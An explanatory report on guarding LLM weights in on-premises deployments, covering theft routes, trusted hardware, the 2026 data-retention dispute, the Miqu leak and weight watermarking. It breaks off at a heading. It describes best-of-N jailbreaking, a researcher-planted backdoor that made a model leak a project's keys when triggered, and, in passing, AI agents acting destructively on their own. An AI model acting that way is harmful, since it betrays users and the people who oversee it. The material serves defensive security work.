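# Protecting model weights in on-premises LLM deployment

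## What on-premises deployment is and how model weights can be stolen

Organisations usually use a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, by sending text to a data centre that the model's maker runs or rents and receiving an answer back. On-premises deployment puts the model on machines inside the customer's own buildings or infrastructure, so the text never leaves. This suits banks, hospitals and governments, which hold records they are not allowed to send elsewhere. It suits the vendor, the company that made and owns the model, much less, because the model is a file that is now stored on the customer's computers.

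### Weights, layers and fine-tuning

The valuable part of that file is the model's weights. An LLM is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple processing units arranged in successive layers, with connections from each layer to the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a weight as the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm has the model predict real text and adjusts the weights whenever the prediction is wrong. After enough training, the weights encode what the model has learned, and anyone who has them and knows the model's design can run or alter the model without the vendor.

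A layer's work is mostly multiplication. The layer takes the numbers X from the layer below, multiplies them by a table of weights W, and passes the product XW upward, with some lighter arithmetic in between. The bottom layers are nearest the incoming text and the top layers nearest the answer. A thief also needs the architecture, meaning the order and arrangement of these multiplications, but keeping it secret is weak protection. RAND (2024) pointed out in a report on securing model weights that an engineer can memorise the architecture and take it out of the building, and that a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

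Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, which adjusts the weights to suit one task. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, for example. Customers often want to fine-tune models on their own records, and a method that locks the weights away can hinder this. Thieves can also use fine-tuning to bypass a model's built-in safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on models whose weights are public, warns of this risk and adds that nobody can recall weights after their release. It treats both as problems that current regulation does not handle.

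Model weights are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND reported estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). Those figures are from 2024, but training a leading system from scratch still costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which a thief avoids spending.

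The file is also smaller than its price suggests. Take a model with 70 billion weights and store each as a 2-byte number:

70,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 140,000,000,000 bytes = 140 GB

A network line that carries 1 gigabit per second moves one eighth of a gigabyte each second, so the copy takes 140 ÷ 0.125 = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes. A pocket-sized drive can hold several such files. The largest models have up to a few trillion parameters (roughly the same as weights), according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Two trillion parameters at 2 bytes each make 4 terabytes, which would take almost nine hours to copy over the same line.

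RAND considers the large size of the weights an advantage for the defender, because terabytes leaving a building are easier to spot than a password. One of its stronger measures is a hardware limit on the rate of outgoing data. At 1 megabit per second, transferring the 140 GB would take 13 days. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about whether such limits are workable. A more basic weakness on a customer's premises is that the customer owns the line and can lift the limit.

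### Who holds the data and who holds the weights

With access through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program calls another, the vendor keeps the weights and the customer sends its text to the vendor. A model offered only this way is closed-weight. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so the customer has both the data and the weights, and theft of the weights is not a concern. RAND excludes open-weight models from its analysis because guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

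On-premises use of a closed-weight model falls between these. Both the data and the weights are on the customer's premises, but the vendor still wants nobody else, including the customer, to be able to read the weights. When the chipmaker NVIDIA introduced a 2026 design for such systems, it described most current use of LLMs as a compromise, in which the leading laboratories protect their models by serving them from the cloud while enterprises would rather process data in environments they control.

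Running a model locally does not guarantee the customer's own privacy either. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a proposal for spreading AI work over many machines, distinguishes data residency (the data stay in a chosen place) from execution confidentiality (the people operating the machine cannot read the data while it computes). A local installation can provide residency and still let the system administrator read every prompt.

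### Four routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 methods attackers can use to steal model weights, in nine categories that range from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Most are ways of getting into the system. The theft itself takes one of four forms and sometimes doesn't require getting in.

The simplest way to steal model weights is to copy the file. The thief doesn't need the main copy, because backups, files left over from training and researchers' temporary duplicates are often less well guarded. Encrypting the stored file helps a great deal if the key is kept elsewhere, but the decrypted weights still have to be in a chip's memory when the model runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that the computation needs the actual values of the inputs and weights, and that methods for computing on encrypted numbers were, as of 2025, too immature for large language models.

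That makes it possible to steal the weights through the hardware. When the service starts, the computer sends the weights over a connection called PCIe to the GPU, the graphics processor that does most of the arithmetic, and they stay in the GPU's own memory for as long as the service runs. On an ordinary server, whoever supplies the infrastructure can read anything in the host's memory, according to Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes the LLM company's hosted service. Probes and altered drivers can also expose PCIe traffic and GPU memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites two earlier attacks. In Hermes, an observer who only recorded PCIe traffic rebuilt neural networks without loss. In TunnelS, a host with modified drivers extracted the contents of GPU memory during idle moments on the same connection, while the model kept answering questions. The path between the GPU's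 memory and its processing units carries even more data, because producing each token requires loading the entire set of weights, according to *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how data centres run these models. For the 70-billion-weight example, that is 140 GB per step, so an eavesdropper who misses some of the weights can try again almost immediately.

Such a thief collects raw bytes with no labels to mark where one layer stops and the next begins. Jain and colleagues argue that this is hardly an obstacle, because the usual software places weights in long unbroken stretches of memory and reads them in the same order every time, which reveals the model's structure. They propose shuffling the layout, with the aim of "cost imposition, not secrecy". They also assume that the host's operating system is trustworthy, which is a large assumption when the host belongs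 to the potential thief.

The next route is to work out the protected part of a model from the exposed part. It applies to designs that keep only a few layers in secure hardware, or give the GPU mathematically disguised weights, and leave everything else exposed. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a vendor fine-tunes a public model on private data and ships the result with its weights disguised. The thief, who owns the device, has the public original, a record of every disguised version that has passed through the GPU, and a little labelled data obtained by querying the model, typically less than 1% of the amount the vendor trained on. The thief uses these to train a surrogate model, a reconstruction of the protected one. The public original helps considerably because it already contains most of the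 finished model's knowledge.

Keeping only a small part of a model secret can fail to protect it. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on models in which only the top layer was secret. Training on the models' answers produced functionally equivalent replicas. Attackers can also recover some weights from answers alone. RAND mentions researchers who used ordinary API access to several OpenAI models to recover their embedding matrices, the tables that link words to a model's internal numbers. It is much less clear whether anyone could recover a full set of weights this way, and the opinions of RAND's experts ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

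Distillation copies a model's behaviour without taking its weights. The thief asks the model many questions, keeps the answers, and trains another model to give similar ones. Developers routinely and legitimately do this to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing it to Claude, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. The copy may not match the original. How close it comes depends on the questions and on what else the thief has (Huang and colleagues measured this for partly hidden models).

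Distillation is harder to notice when the model runs on the customer's premises. Anthropic could detect those accounts because their traffic went to its own service. An on-premises customer pays to keep its queries in-house, so the vendor sees neither their number nor their pattern. The vendor could build a query limit into the sealed software, but the limit would have to be loose enough for a bank with thousands of employees, and a thief could probably still distill the model slowly without exceeding it.

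### Three kinds of thief

An outside attacker is a hacker who has broken into the customer's network. The vendor and the customer both want to stop this attacker, and good ordinary security protects both. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in five countries, advises organisations that run models somebody else developed. It recommends encrypting the weights, keeping the keys in a tamper-resistant device called a hardware security module, isolating the weights in a restricted zone of the network, and limiting the data that interfaces return to what a task needs.

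An insider is a disloyal employee who already has a password and perhaps a key to the server room. Disk encryption does little to stop someone whose job includes decrypting the disk. The defence is to limit and divide authority, so the NSA guidance calls for two-person control over access to weights. RAND's five-level security scale addresses insiders only from the third level, and RAND warns that they are among the biggest remaining risks at the second. The third level adds measures including an insider-threat programme and software that lets staff use the weights without being able to copy them. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable.

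A customer is hostile when its own management decides to steal the weights. Access logs, two-person rules and encrypted disks all fail against such a customer because the customer administers them. The NSA guidance is written for customers, so it assumes they are honest. RAND names on-premises deployment as one of five settings in which weights need protection, but it wrote its measures for AI developers to apply to themselves.

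If the customer steals the weights, the vendor can sue, provided it can prove what happened. A company with an address and a bank account is easier to sue than an anonymous hacker. Any protection beyond the law has to be built into a machine that the customer possesses but cannot open.

### Trusted hardware and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area of a computer that the owner and operating system are not supposed to be able to read. The hardware blocks even the core of the operating system from accessing the TEE's memory, and it turns off the debugging tools programmers normally use to watch a program run. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that software alone could not do this, because someone who controls the operating system can disable or bypass a protection that is part of it.

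The vendor still has to know, from a distance, that the weights are going into a real TEE with the right program in it. Attestation answers this, in a few steps:

1. As the TEE starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads, beginning with the earliest start-up code.
2. The hardware signs the fingerprints with a secret key that never leaves it.
3. The vendor, or a service acting for the vendor, checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the fingerprints match the software it approved. A change to the software produces a different fingerprint.
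4. If both checks succeed, the service releases the key that decrypts the weights, and only that TEE receives it.

Until the last step, the customer has only an encrypted file. The scheme depends on the signing key staying secret. Anyone who extracted that key could sign a false statement that an unprotected machine is protected, and the vendor would send the decryption key to that machine.

A sound TEE therefore protects the stored weight file and prevents administrators, including hackers who have gained administrator access, from reading the weights in memory while the model runs. The GPU and its link to the main processor need the same protection. Even then, according to Jain and colleagues, NVIDIA's confidential-computing chips control who may read GPU memory but do not encrypt its contents, so a physical probe could in principle still read unencrypted weights there. A TEE also doesn't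 prevent distillation, because the model still has to return its answers to users.

### Three parties who do not trust each other

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a March 2026 post on the company's developer site, describes the problem that TEEs are meant to solve ("AI factory" is NVIDIA's term for a data centre devoted to AI). The model owner fears that whoever runs the machines will extract the weights. The infrastructure owner fears that software from the model owner or a tenant contains malicious code that will attack the host. The data owner fears that the infrastructure owner will read the data during processing and that the model owner will misuse or leak them. NVIDIA attributes these fears to the fact that ordinary computers hold data and models unencrypted while working on them, and proposes that all three parties trust attested hardware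 instead of one another.

In an on-premises deployment, the data owner and the infrastructure owner are usually the same party. A hospital that owns the records, for example, also owns the servers, though a contractor hired to run them would be a separate party. When one party owns both, the data owner has little to fear from the infrastructure owner beyond its own insiders. The operator can still switch the machine off, the one power NVIDIA concedes to it in any case, but this mainly harms the customer itself.

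On-premises deployment increases the vendor's risk because the customer also controls the hardware. In a public cloud, a customer who wanted the weights would have to get past the cloud company, which has its own reputation to protect. On premises there is no such intermediary, and the customer, who has the most use for the weights, has unsupervised access to the machine for years.

The customer also takes a risk, because it must let a vendor's system that it cannot inspect into its network and give that system confidential documents. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of the design documents for these systems, states that the hardware does not protect against a malicious software image supplied by the model provider. The vendor and customer have to agree beforehand on signed software, permitted network paths and logging rules. When the stakes are high, the customer may also ask for an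 audit or a source code review.

The same document excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing or power consumption. Excluding physical attacks is tolerable in a guarded cloud data centre but much harder to accept in a building that belongs to the suspect. RAND's fourth security level calls for TEEs that include protection against physical attack.

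## Why customers want models on their own machines: the 2026 dispute over data retention

Vendors accept the risk of installing a closed-weight model in a customer's building mainly because some customers cannot or will not send their text to someone else's computers. Many of those customers had settled for a compromise called zero data retention (ZDR), under which the vendor processes a prompt, returns the answer and stores neither. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew ZDR for its strongest models, and Microsoft, Palantir and OpenAI became involved in the dispute that followed.

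### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to approved partners. Anthropic announced in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* that it would keep all prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offered these models. Forrester, a consultancy, noted in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that this overrode earlier zero-data-retention agreements. The terms for other Claude models did not change. Consumer accounts were also unaffected because Anthropic already stored their chats.

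Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also consist of requests that look harmless individually. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also cited the theft of business customers' credentials and AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) that behave destructively on their own. A filter that checks each request without keeping a record cannot connect such events. Anthropic said the rule had nothing to do with training, and that it had never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission.

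This is a good argument for storing text for some period. It doesn't explain why the period should be 30 days, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out. It also doesn't require the vendor to store the text, and the eventual compromise relied on the vendor not having to.

Under the rule, Anthropic's employees could open a stored conversation only if it was flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations using tools that blocked copying, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the text after 30 days unless a safety investigation or a legal duty required it to keep some. It could keep flagged content for up to two years, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to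 temporarily ban its employees*. For customers who reached Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform, the text stayed within that cloud.

### The backlash and OpenAI's reply

Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes an Anthropic report predicting that the retention rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and would endanger the business if competitors did not follow. On June 10 Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms. According to Windows Central, Microsoft worried that an investigation of flagged text could expose customer data or company details to a rival. Forlini (2026), in *As OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, quotes an anonymous adviser, whose firm works closely with Anthropic,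 who described companies' "almost allergic reaction".

In July two chief executives made a broader complaint. One was Alex Karp of the data-analysis company Palantir, who said on CNBC that the AI laboratories charged too much and that other chief executives were getting "no value" from their tools, according to Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026). He also accused the laboratories of extracting their customers' proprietary data, according to Nolan's *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (2026).

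Satya Nadella of Microsoft made a more careful version of the argument, which he called the "Reverse Information Paradox". As Raj (2026) explains in *Satya Nadella coins 'Reverse Information Paradox', flags AI risks*, the name refers to a puzzle from the economist Kenneth Arrow, in which a buyer cannot judge what information is worth until the seller reveals it, and by then the buyer has it for free. Nadella argued that with AI the buyer gives information away. To get useful work from a model, a company has to pay for it and also reveal how the company operates, through its prompts, the tools its agents use and especially its corrections of the model's mistakes.

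Both men had a commercial interest in the issue. Nolan observed that Microsoft offers the private cloud environments Nadella recommended, and that Palantir's main product lets companies use any model without exposing their know-how. Their complaint also concerned learning from customers' data, which Anthropic's rule did not permit. Some security experts told Forlini it was possible that laboratories could still gain insights into how customers work without training directly on their text.

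Nolan mentions a separate motive for leaving hosted models. The US government had recently blocked access to Fable 5, and companies that rely on a model for crucial work don't want anyone to be able to switch it off overnight. Running the model on site does not always prevent this. If the weights are encrypted and the vendor controls the key broker, the vendor can refuse to release the key the next time the system starts.

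OpenAI took advantage of the dispute on August 19, when it restated its ZDR promise in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer's text stays on storage that the customer controls, and automated systems examine related interactions together. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives a signal with the category and severity of the activity. Its staff cannot read the text unless the customer chooses to share it, for example to appeal a decision. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI must report by law and keeps for manual review.

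Under this system, "zero retention" means that the customer stores the text and OpenAI retains nothing. However, OpenAI's current developer terms let it make a model ineligible for zero data retention for specific customers after notifying them in writing. It can then keep their text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, without human review unless the law requires it. It can also let staff read flagged content if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

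### Where Anthropic's policy stands now

On September 1 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. A public beta followed on November 23. Customers still have to keep prompts and answers from Fable and Mythos for 30 days, but they can now store them in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Metz reports that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud provider, scans the stored text in occasional 15-minute sessions. When it detects a suspicious pattern, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic. The customer decides how to respond, and Anthropic cannot read the related text.

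The alerts that security teams collect contain neither prompts nor answers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays for storage and has to find people to investigate the alerts, which may be the larger expense.

The original rule remains the default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos as subject to 30-day retention. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR for internal business applications while they move to EFS, but Anthropic may change or withdraw this arrangement. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic did not extend the rule to the latest version of Opus, another line of Claude models.

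| Arrangement | Who stores the text | What the vendor's staff can see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Fable and Mythos | Anthropic or the cloud provider, for at least 30 days | Conversations that automated systems flag |
| Anthropic's EFS with all options on | The customer, for 30 days | An alert without the text |
| OpenAI's ZDR | Nobody, apart from flagged images | A safety signal about a single request |
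| OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The category and severity of a flagged pattern |

In all four arrangements, the prompt still goes to servers outside the customer's building, which ordinarily hold it unencrypted while the model processes it. The arrangements differ in what happens afterwards. Some by-products can outlast the text. For example, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that screen requests, even for customers with ZDR. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) advises buyers to ask about logs, metadata and which countries' authorities could gain access to the servers.

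### What law and contract require

The rules that push banks and hospitals towards on-premises models usually allow outsourcing under certain conditions. Under Article 28 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, a company that processes personal data on behalf of another may not bring in a further processor "without prior specific or general written authorisation of the controller", the organisation that decides what the data are for. If the authorisation is general, the company must announce each new processor so that the controller can object. Anthropic's customers said that, in practice, adding a vendor that stores data means notifying all of their own customers and updating contracts, which could take a payroll firm with thousands of clients months.

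Willing reports that regulated firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates the GDPR. That is too broad, because the GDPR covers only personal data and allows a processor to store it for a defined purpose under a suitable contract.

Similarly, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets a US hospital give patient records to a contractor if the hospital "obtains satisfactory assurance that the business associate will appropriately safeguard the information". The hospital normally gets this assurance through a written agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI both sign such agreements, but only some of their products and settings qualify, so the feature a hospital wants may not be covered.

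The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires European banks' contracts with technology suppliers to name the regions or countries where the supplier will process and store data. The supplier must give notice before changing them. A hosted model can meet these requirements if the vendor commits to a region. A European public body that wants its files beyond the reach of foreign courts is harder to satisfy, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 obliges American providers to hand over data they control even when the data are stored abroad. If the stored data are encrypted with keys that the customer holds, the vendor has less to hand over.

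Other restrictions limit who may read the data, and Anthropic's customers mentioned privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports as examples. EFS deals with this by sending alerts to the customer's own cleared staff. No retention policy helps an agency whose classified network has no internet connection.

### Four ways out

Zero data retention (ZDR) is the easiest alternative. The customer gets the strongest hosted models and needs no hardware, but has to trust the vendor not to retain its data, and both vendors have kept the right to change the terms.

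Confidential inference replaces part of that trust with hardware. The model runs inside a TEE in someone else's cloud, and the customer checks an attestation before sending any text. Metz reports that OpenAI is testing a version of this with a small group. Confidential inference suits vendors because the weights stay on machines that they or their cloud partners control. But the text still leaves the customer's building, so this approach won't work for isolated networks or for organisations whose contracts forbid any transfer.

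Running an open-weight model on the customer's own hardware keeps the customer's text on site. Running a closed-weight model there, as Amazon's cloud business offers with Claude, also keeps the text on site and gives the customer a stronger model. Only the on-site closed-weight model puts secret weights within reach of a hostile customer, so its advantage over an open-weight model must be worth that risk.

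### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models have become a serious substitute for closed ones. In July, Nolan reported that they were closing the performance gap with the leading closed models and that the most advanced of them came from Chinese companies. Vercel, a web-hosting company, reported that open models accounted for 29% of the traffic through its AI gateway.

Open models have not caught up with closed ones on every task. Forlini notes that companies running open models may miss the most advanced abilities in areas such as coding and financial analysis. Morgan (2026), in *I'm the cofounder of the world’s largest platform to run open models*, describes a financial technology company that moved most of its engineering work to open models and cut its spending on tokens by 30%, but kept the leading closed models for complex problems. Morgan runs Ollama, whose software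 runs open models, and the company is one of its clients, but splitting the work this way is plausible. Morgan also puts DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model, within 0.6 points of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on coding tasks, at about a thirteenth of the cost, but does not name the test.

As the gap between closed and open-weight models narrows, stolen weights become less valuable to an ordinary customer. Suppose a bank copies a closed model on the day of its release, and an open-weight model matches it some months later. The bank could then download an equally good model legally and for free, and it would have spent some of those months getting the stolen copy to run. The brief advantage is a small reward for risking a lawsuit and the loss of a supplier. The stolen copy would keep its advantage longer at a bank that refuses to use Chinese models.

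Other thieves would value the weights more. A rival laboratory could study the model or build on it. A hostile state might want to remove the safeguards from a model such as Mythos, which Anthropic restricts to approved partners. A model that a vendor has fine-tuned on private medical records may have no open equivalent. The vendor's loss can also exceed the thief's gain, because customers probably pay most for a model during the months when it is ahead. Other laboratories may catch up partly by copying, since Anthropic has accused laboratories including DeepSeek of distilling Claude.

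### The work that falls to the customer

A customer that downloads the weights also takes over the vendor's safety work. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises an October 2026 joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA on this subject. Vendors of closed models often supply filters and monitoring, while open-weight models frequently come as files alone. Compressing or fine-tuning a model can also accidentally weaken its safety training without hurting its performance.

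Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend that customers start by checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one the developer published, because testing a model's behaviour cannot establish this. To show the risk of tampering, researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor (a harmful behaviour set off by a secret trigger) in an open-weight model from Alibaba. When they ran the model in a coding tool, the trigger made it hand over a project's passwords or keys.

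After installation, the customer needs input filters, output checks, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight, and has to update them as new attacks appear. The customer also has to monitor patterns across many requests, which was the reason Anthropic gave for keeping data. A bank that moves to an open-weight model to avoid the 30-day rule still has to notice when someone uses a stolen password, and may have to store its own prompts to do so.

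### Whether local means private

Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, tested what happens to a prompt that never leaves the machine. They studied two popular desktop applications, LM Studio and Ollama, and llama.cpp, the program that does the computing, using four open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion weights. They put a fresh random identifier in each prompt and later looked for it in places where it should no longer be. They considered three attackers, none of whom controlled the operating system: another program running under the same user account, a legitimate user of a shared server, and a supplier of malicious model files.

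The researchers fed the model-file loader deliberately damaged files and then ran more than 12 million automated tests in 24 hours. The loader never crashed or successfully loaded a malformed file. This doesn't prove the loader is safe, since the tests could cover only part of the possible inputs.

The results for memory were much worse. After the model had answered, 13 or 14 readable copies of each prompt remained in the program's memory. When the researchers ran sessions for twelve users one after another on the same server, they recovered 110 copies of text from eleven of them. In ordinary operation, the software duplicates a prompt as it converts it from one format to another, then releases the memory without erasing it. A patch that erased some of these copies reduced their number to 78 and the volume of recoverable text by 69%, but text from eleven of the twelve users was still there.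 The difficulty is finding every copy, since erasing the model's own working memory changed response times by less than 0.6%.

The desktop applications could also leave prompts on disk in readable form. On a shared server, a flaw in llama.cpp let one logged-in user restore another user's saved conversation. The attack succeeded in all 200 trials.

Response times also leaked information. The server reuses its calculations for the beginnings of recent prompts, so a new prompt with the same beginning gets a faster answer. An attacker can guess how someone else's prompt starts, send the guess and time the reply. Ibrahim and colleagues could tell matching from non-matching beginnings perfectly for all four models, even over a real long-distance connection.

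These results come from consumer software and small models, and a hospital's professionally managed server may do better. They do not show text returning to a vendor. Instead, colleagues, other users of the server and malicious programs on the same computer gain access, which matters to a bank that must keep its deal-making staff's files from its traders. Some owners accidentally expose their systems further. On July 4, 2026, the researchers counted 32,723 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach.

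A TEE could keep other programs on the machine from reading leftover prompts in memory, but it would not fix the flaw in llama.cpp, because the server itself sends the conversation to the wrong user.

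## A model leaked by a customer: Mistral in January 2024

In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers posted the weights of an unreleased Mistral model online. Mistral, a French company best known for open-weight models, had shared this one with only a few early customers. The case is still the clearest public example of an insider at a customer taking a vendor's weights.

### How the model got out

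On or about January 28, according to VentureBeat, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a model to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The same day, an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link on the message board 4chan. The upload, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, contained one model with 70 billion weights in three file sizes: 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB.

The files were smaller than the 140 GB that a model of this size takes up at 16 bits per weight, because they were quantised, meaning that they stored each weight with fewer digits. The largest used about 5.6 bits per weight:

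48.8 GB × 8 bits ÷ 70 billion weights ≈ 5.6 bits

Quantisation costs some accuracy but lets smaller computers run the model, and a smaller file is quicker to steal.

Users soon suspected that the model was Mistral's. The upload's instructions gave the same prompt format (the layout a model expects for a user's text) as Mistral's models. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". The model was also surprisingly good. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open-weight model at the time, in most early tests, and that only GPT-4 beat it on one benchmark. Some people guessed that Mistral had leaked it on purpose.

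About three days after the upload, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had trained the model from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 to start work quickly with a few selected customers, and had distributed it "quite openly". Mensch didn't name the customer or the employee, or say what the watermark was or whether it had helped to find them.

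Mensch also didn't demand that the files come down. He proposed an edit to the leaker's Hugging Face page, titled *Might consider attribution*, and dozens of amused users replied. Ten months later the files were still there, with 980 likes. Mensch could joke about the leak because the model was old and he was already promising better ones. A vendor that lost its best current model would probably react differently.

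In the same thread, users asked Mistral for the 16-bit weights, and some had already converted the leaked file back to that format. The conversion doesn't restore the lost precision, but it produces a file that people can train further. One user fine-tuned it and published the result as *Senku 70B Full GGUF*. Another, wolfram, made *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, a larger model with 120 layers, by stacking three overlapping blocks of the original 80. Mistral had withheld its full-precision weights from customers, but this did little to stop people from building on the leak.

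RAND counted one known case, "and arguably two", in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the best models of its time. It cited Mistral's leak and the March 2023 leak of a Meta model.

### Leaks since then

No later leak of closed weights from a customer's site seems to have become public by early December 2026. Mistral did have source code stolen, but from its own systems. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reported in May 2026 that a group called TeamPCP had taken about 450 code repositories, some 5 GB, and wanted $25,000 for them. When similar code went on sale in September, Mistral denied a second breach (Amir, 2026, *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*).

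In April 2026 unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at those companies probably had access. There is no sign that anyone copied the weights, but his reasoning also applies to on-premises weights if many of the customer's staff can open the file.

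The lack of public cases is weak evidence of safety. A vendor whose weights leak and the customer responsible both have reasons to keep quiet, and RAND points out that publicly known attacks are only a subset of those that occur.

### What contracts and licences can do

A contract gives the vendor a claim against the customer. It can limit the number of copies, restrict who may open them, let the vendor inspect the logs, and make the customer liable for what its employees do. Liability probably matters most, because it gives the customer a reason to watch its staff before a leak happens. The employee has usually signed nothing with the vendor but can still be prosecuted. The law firm Quinn Emanuel cites a former Google engineer whom a US court convicted of stealing trade secrets. He had evaded Google's data loss prevention systems by pasting source code into PDF files.

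The vendor has much less legal power over strangers who download a leaked file, because they never agreed to its licence. The hobbyist wolfram argued that no licence could bind them anyway, because nobody owns the copyright in weights that a machine produced. A court might disagree, but a vendor would have to win that argument before it could rely on copyright.

Trade-secret law may suit vendors better. Wu and Zheng (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, note that patents do not easily cover datasets or pure algorithms, and that copyright covers only the form in which code or data is written. Trade-secret protection covers more, arises automatically and requires no publication. They describe a Shenzhen case in which a company used essentially the same recommendation algorithm as a rival, and the two development teams overlapped. The company argued that the algorithm relied on a published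 model and so could not be secret, but the court protected the algorithm. Mistral had built on Llama 2, so a vendor in its position might face the same defence.

But courts generally expect the owner of a secret to have taken reasonable steps to protect it, and the phrase "distributed quite openly" would make that harder to prove in such a lawsuit. It is also hard to argue that a file is still secret after thousands of people have downloaded it.

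### How a vendor marks its weights

To enforce a contract, the vendor has to show which customer's copy leaked. It can do this by giving each customer a slightly different version of the model. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) addresses this situation. Researchers call the identifying differences watermarks or fingerprints, and the two terms overlap.

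One kind of mark sits in the numbers themselves. A simplified version works like this:

1. The vendor secretly picks 10,000 weights and assigns each a random sign, plus or minus.
2. It moves each weight by 0.001 in the direction of its sign. If a typical weight is about 0.02 in size, that is a change of 5%.
3. To read the mark, the vendor multiplies each of these weights by its secret sign and adds up the results.

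The small changes all push the total the same way, so they add 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The original weights have no relation to the secret signs, so they mostly cancel out and contribute only roughly 0.02 × √10,000 = 2 in either direction. A total near 10 therefore means the mark is present. Moving the weights the opposite way gives a total near −10, so each group of weights can store one binary digit, and ten groups can distinguish 1,024 customers.

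The same arithmetic shows why a mark can survive compression. If quantisation changes each weight by a random 0.0025 or so, the errors add up to only about 0.0025 × √10,000 = 0.25. Two customers who compare their copies are a bigger threat to the mark, because they can see which weights differ and scramble them.

Reading this mark requires the file. If a thief keeps the file and sells only access to the model, the vendor needs a mark it can detect by querying the model. The usual method, according to *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, is to train the model to give odd, predefined answers to a few secret prompts. The vendor then sends those prompts to the suspect model and counts the expected answers. A thief can spot and filter out such answers, so the paper proposes spreading a faint statistical pattern through all the model's responses on a chosen subject or in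 a chosen language, such as French. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) aims to make it easier to mark many copies by generating the fingerprint's weights from a text description.

### Whether the marks survive

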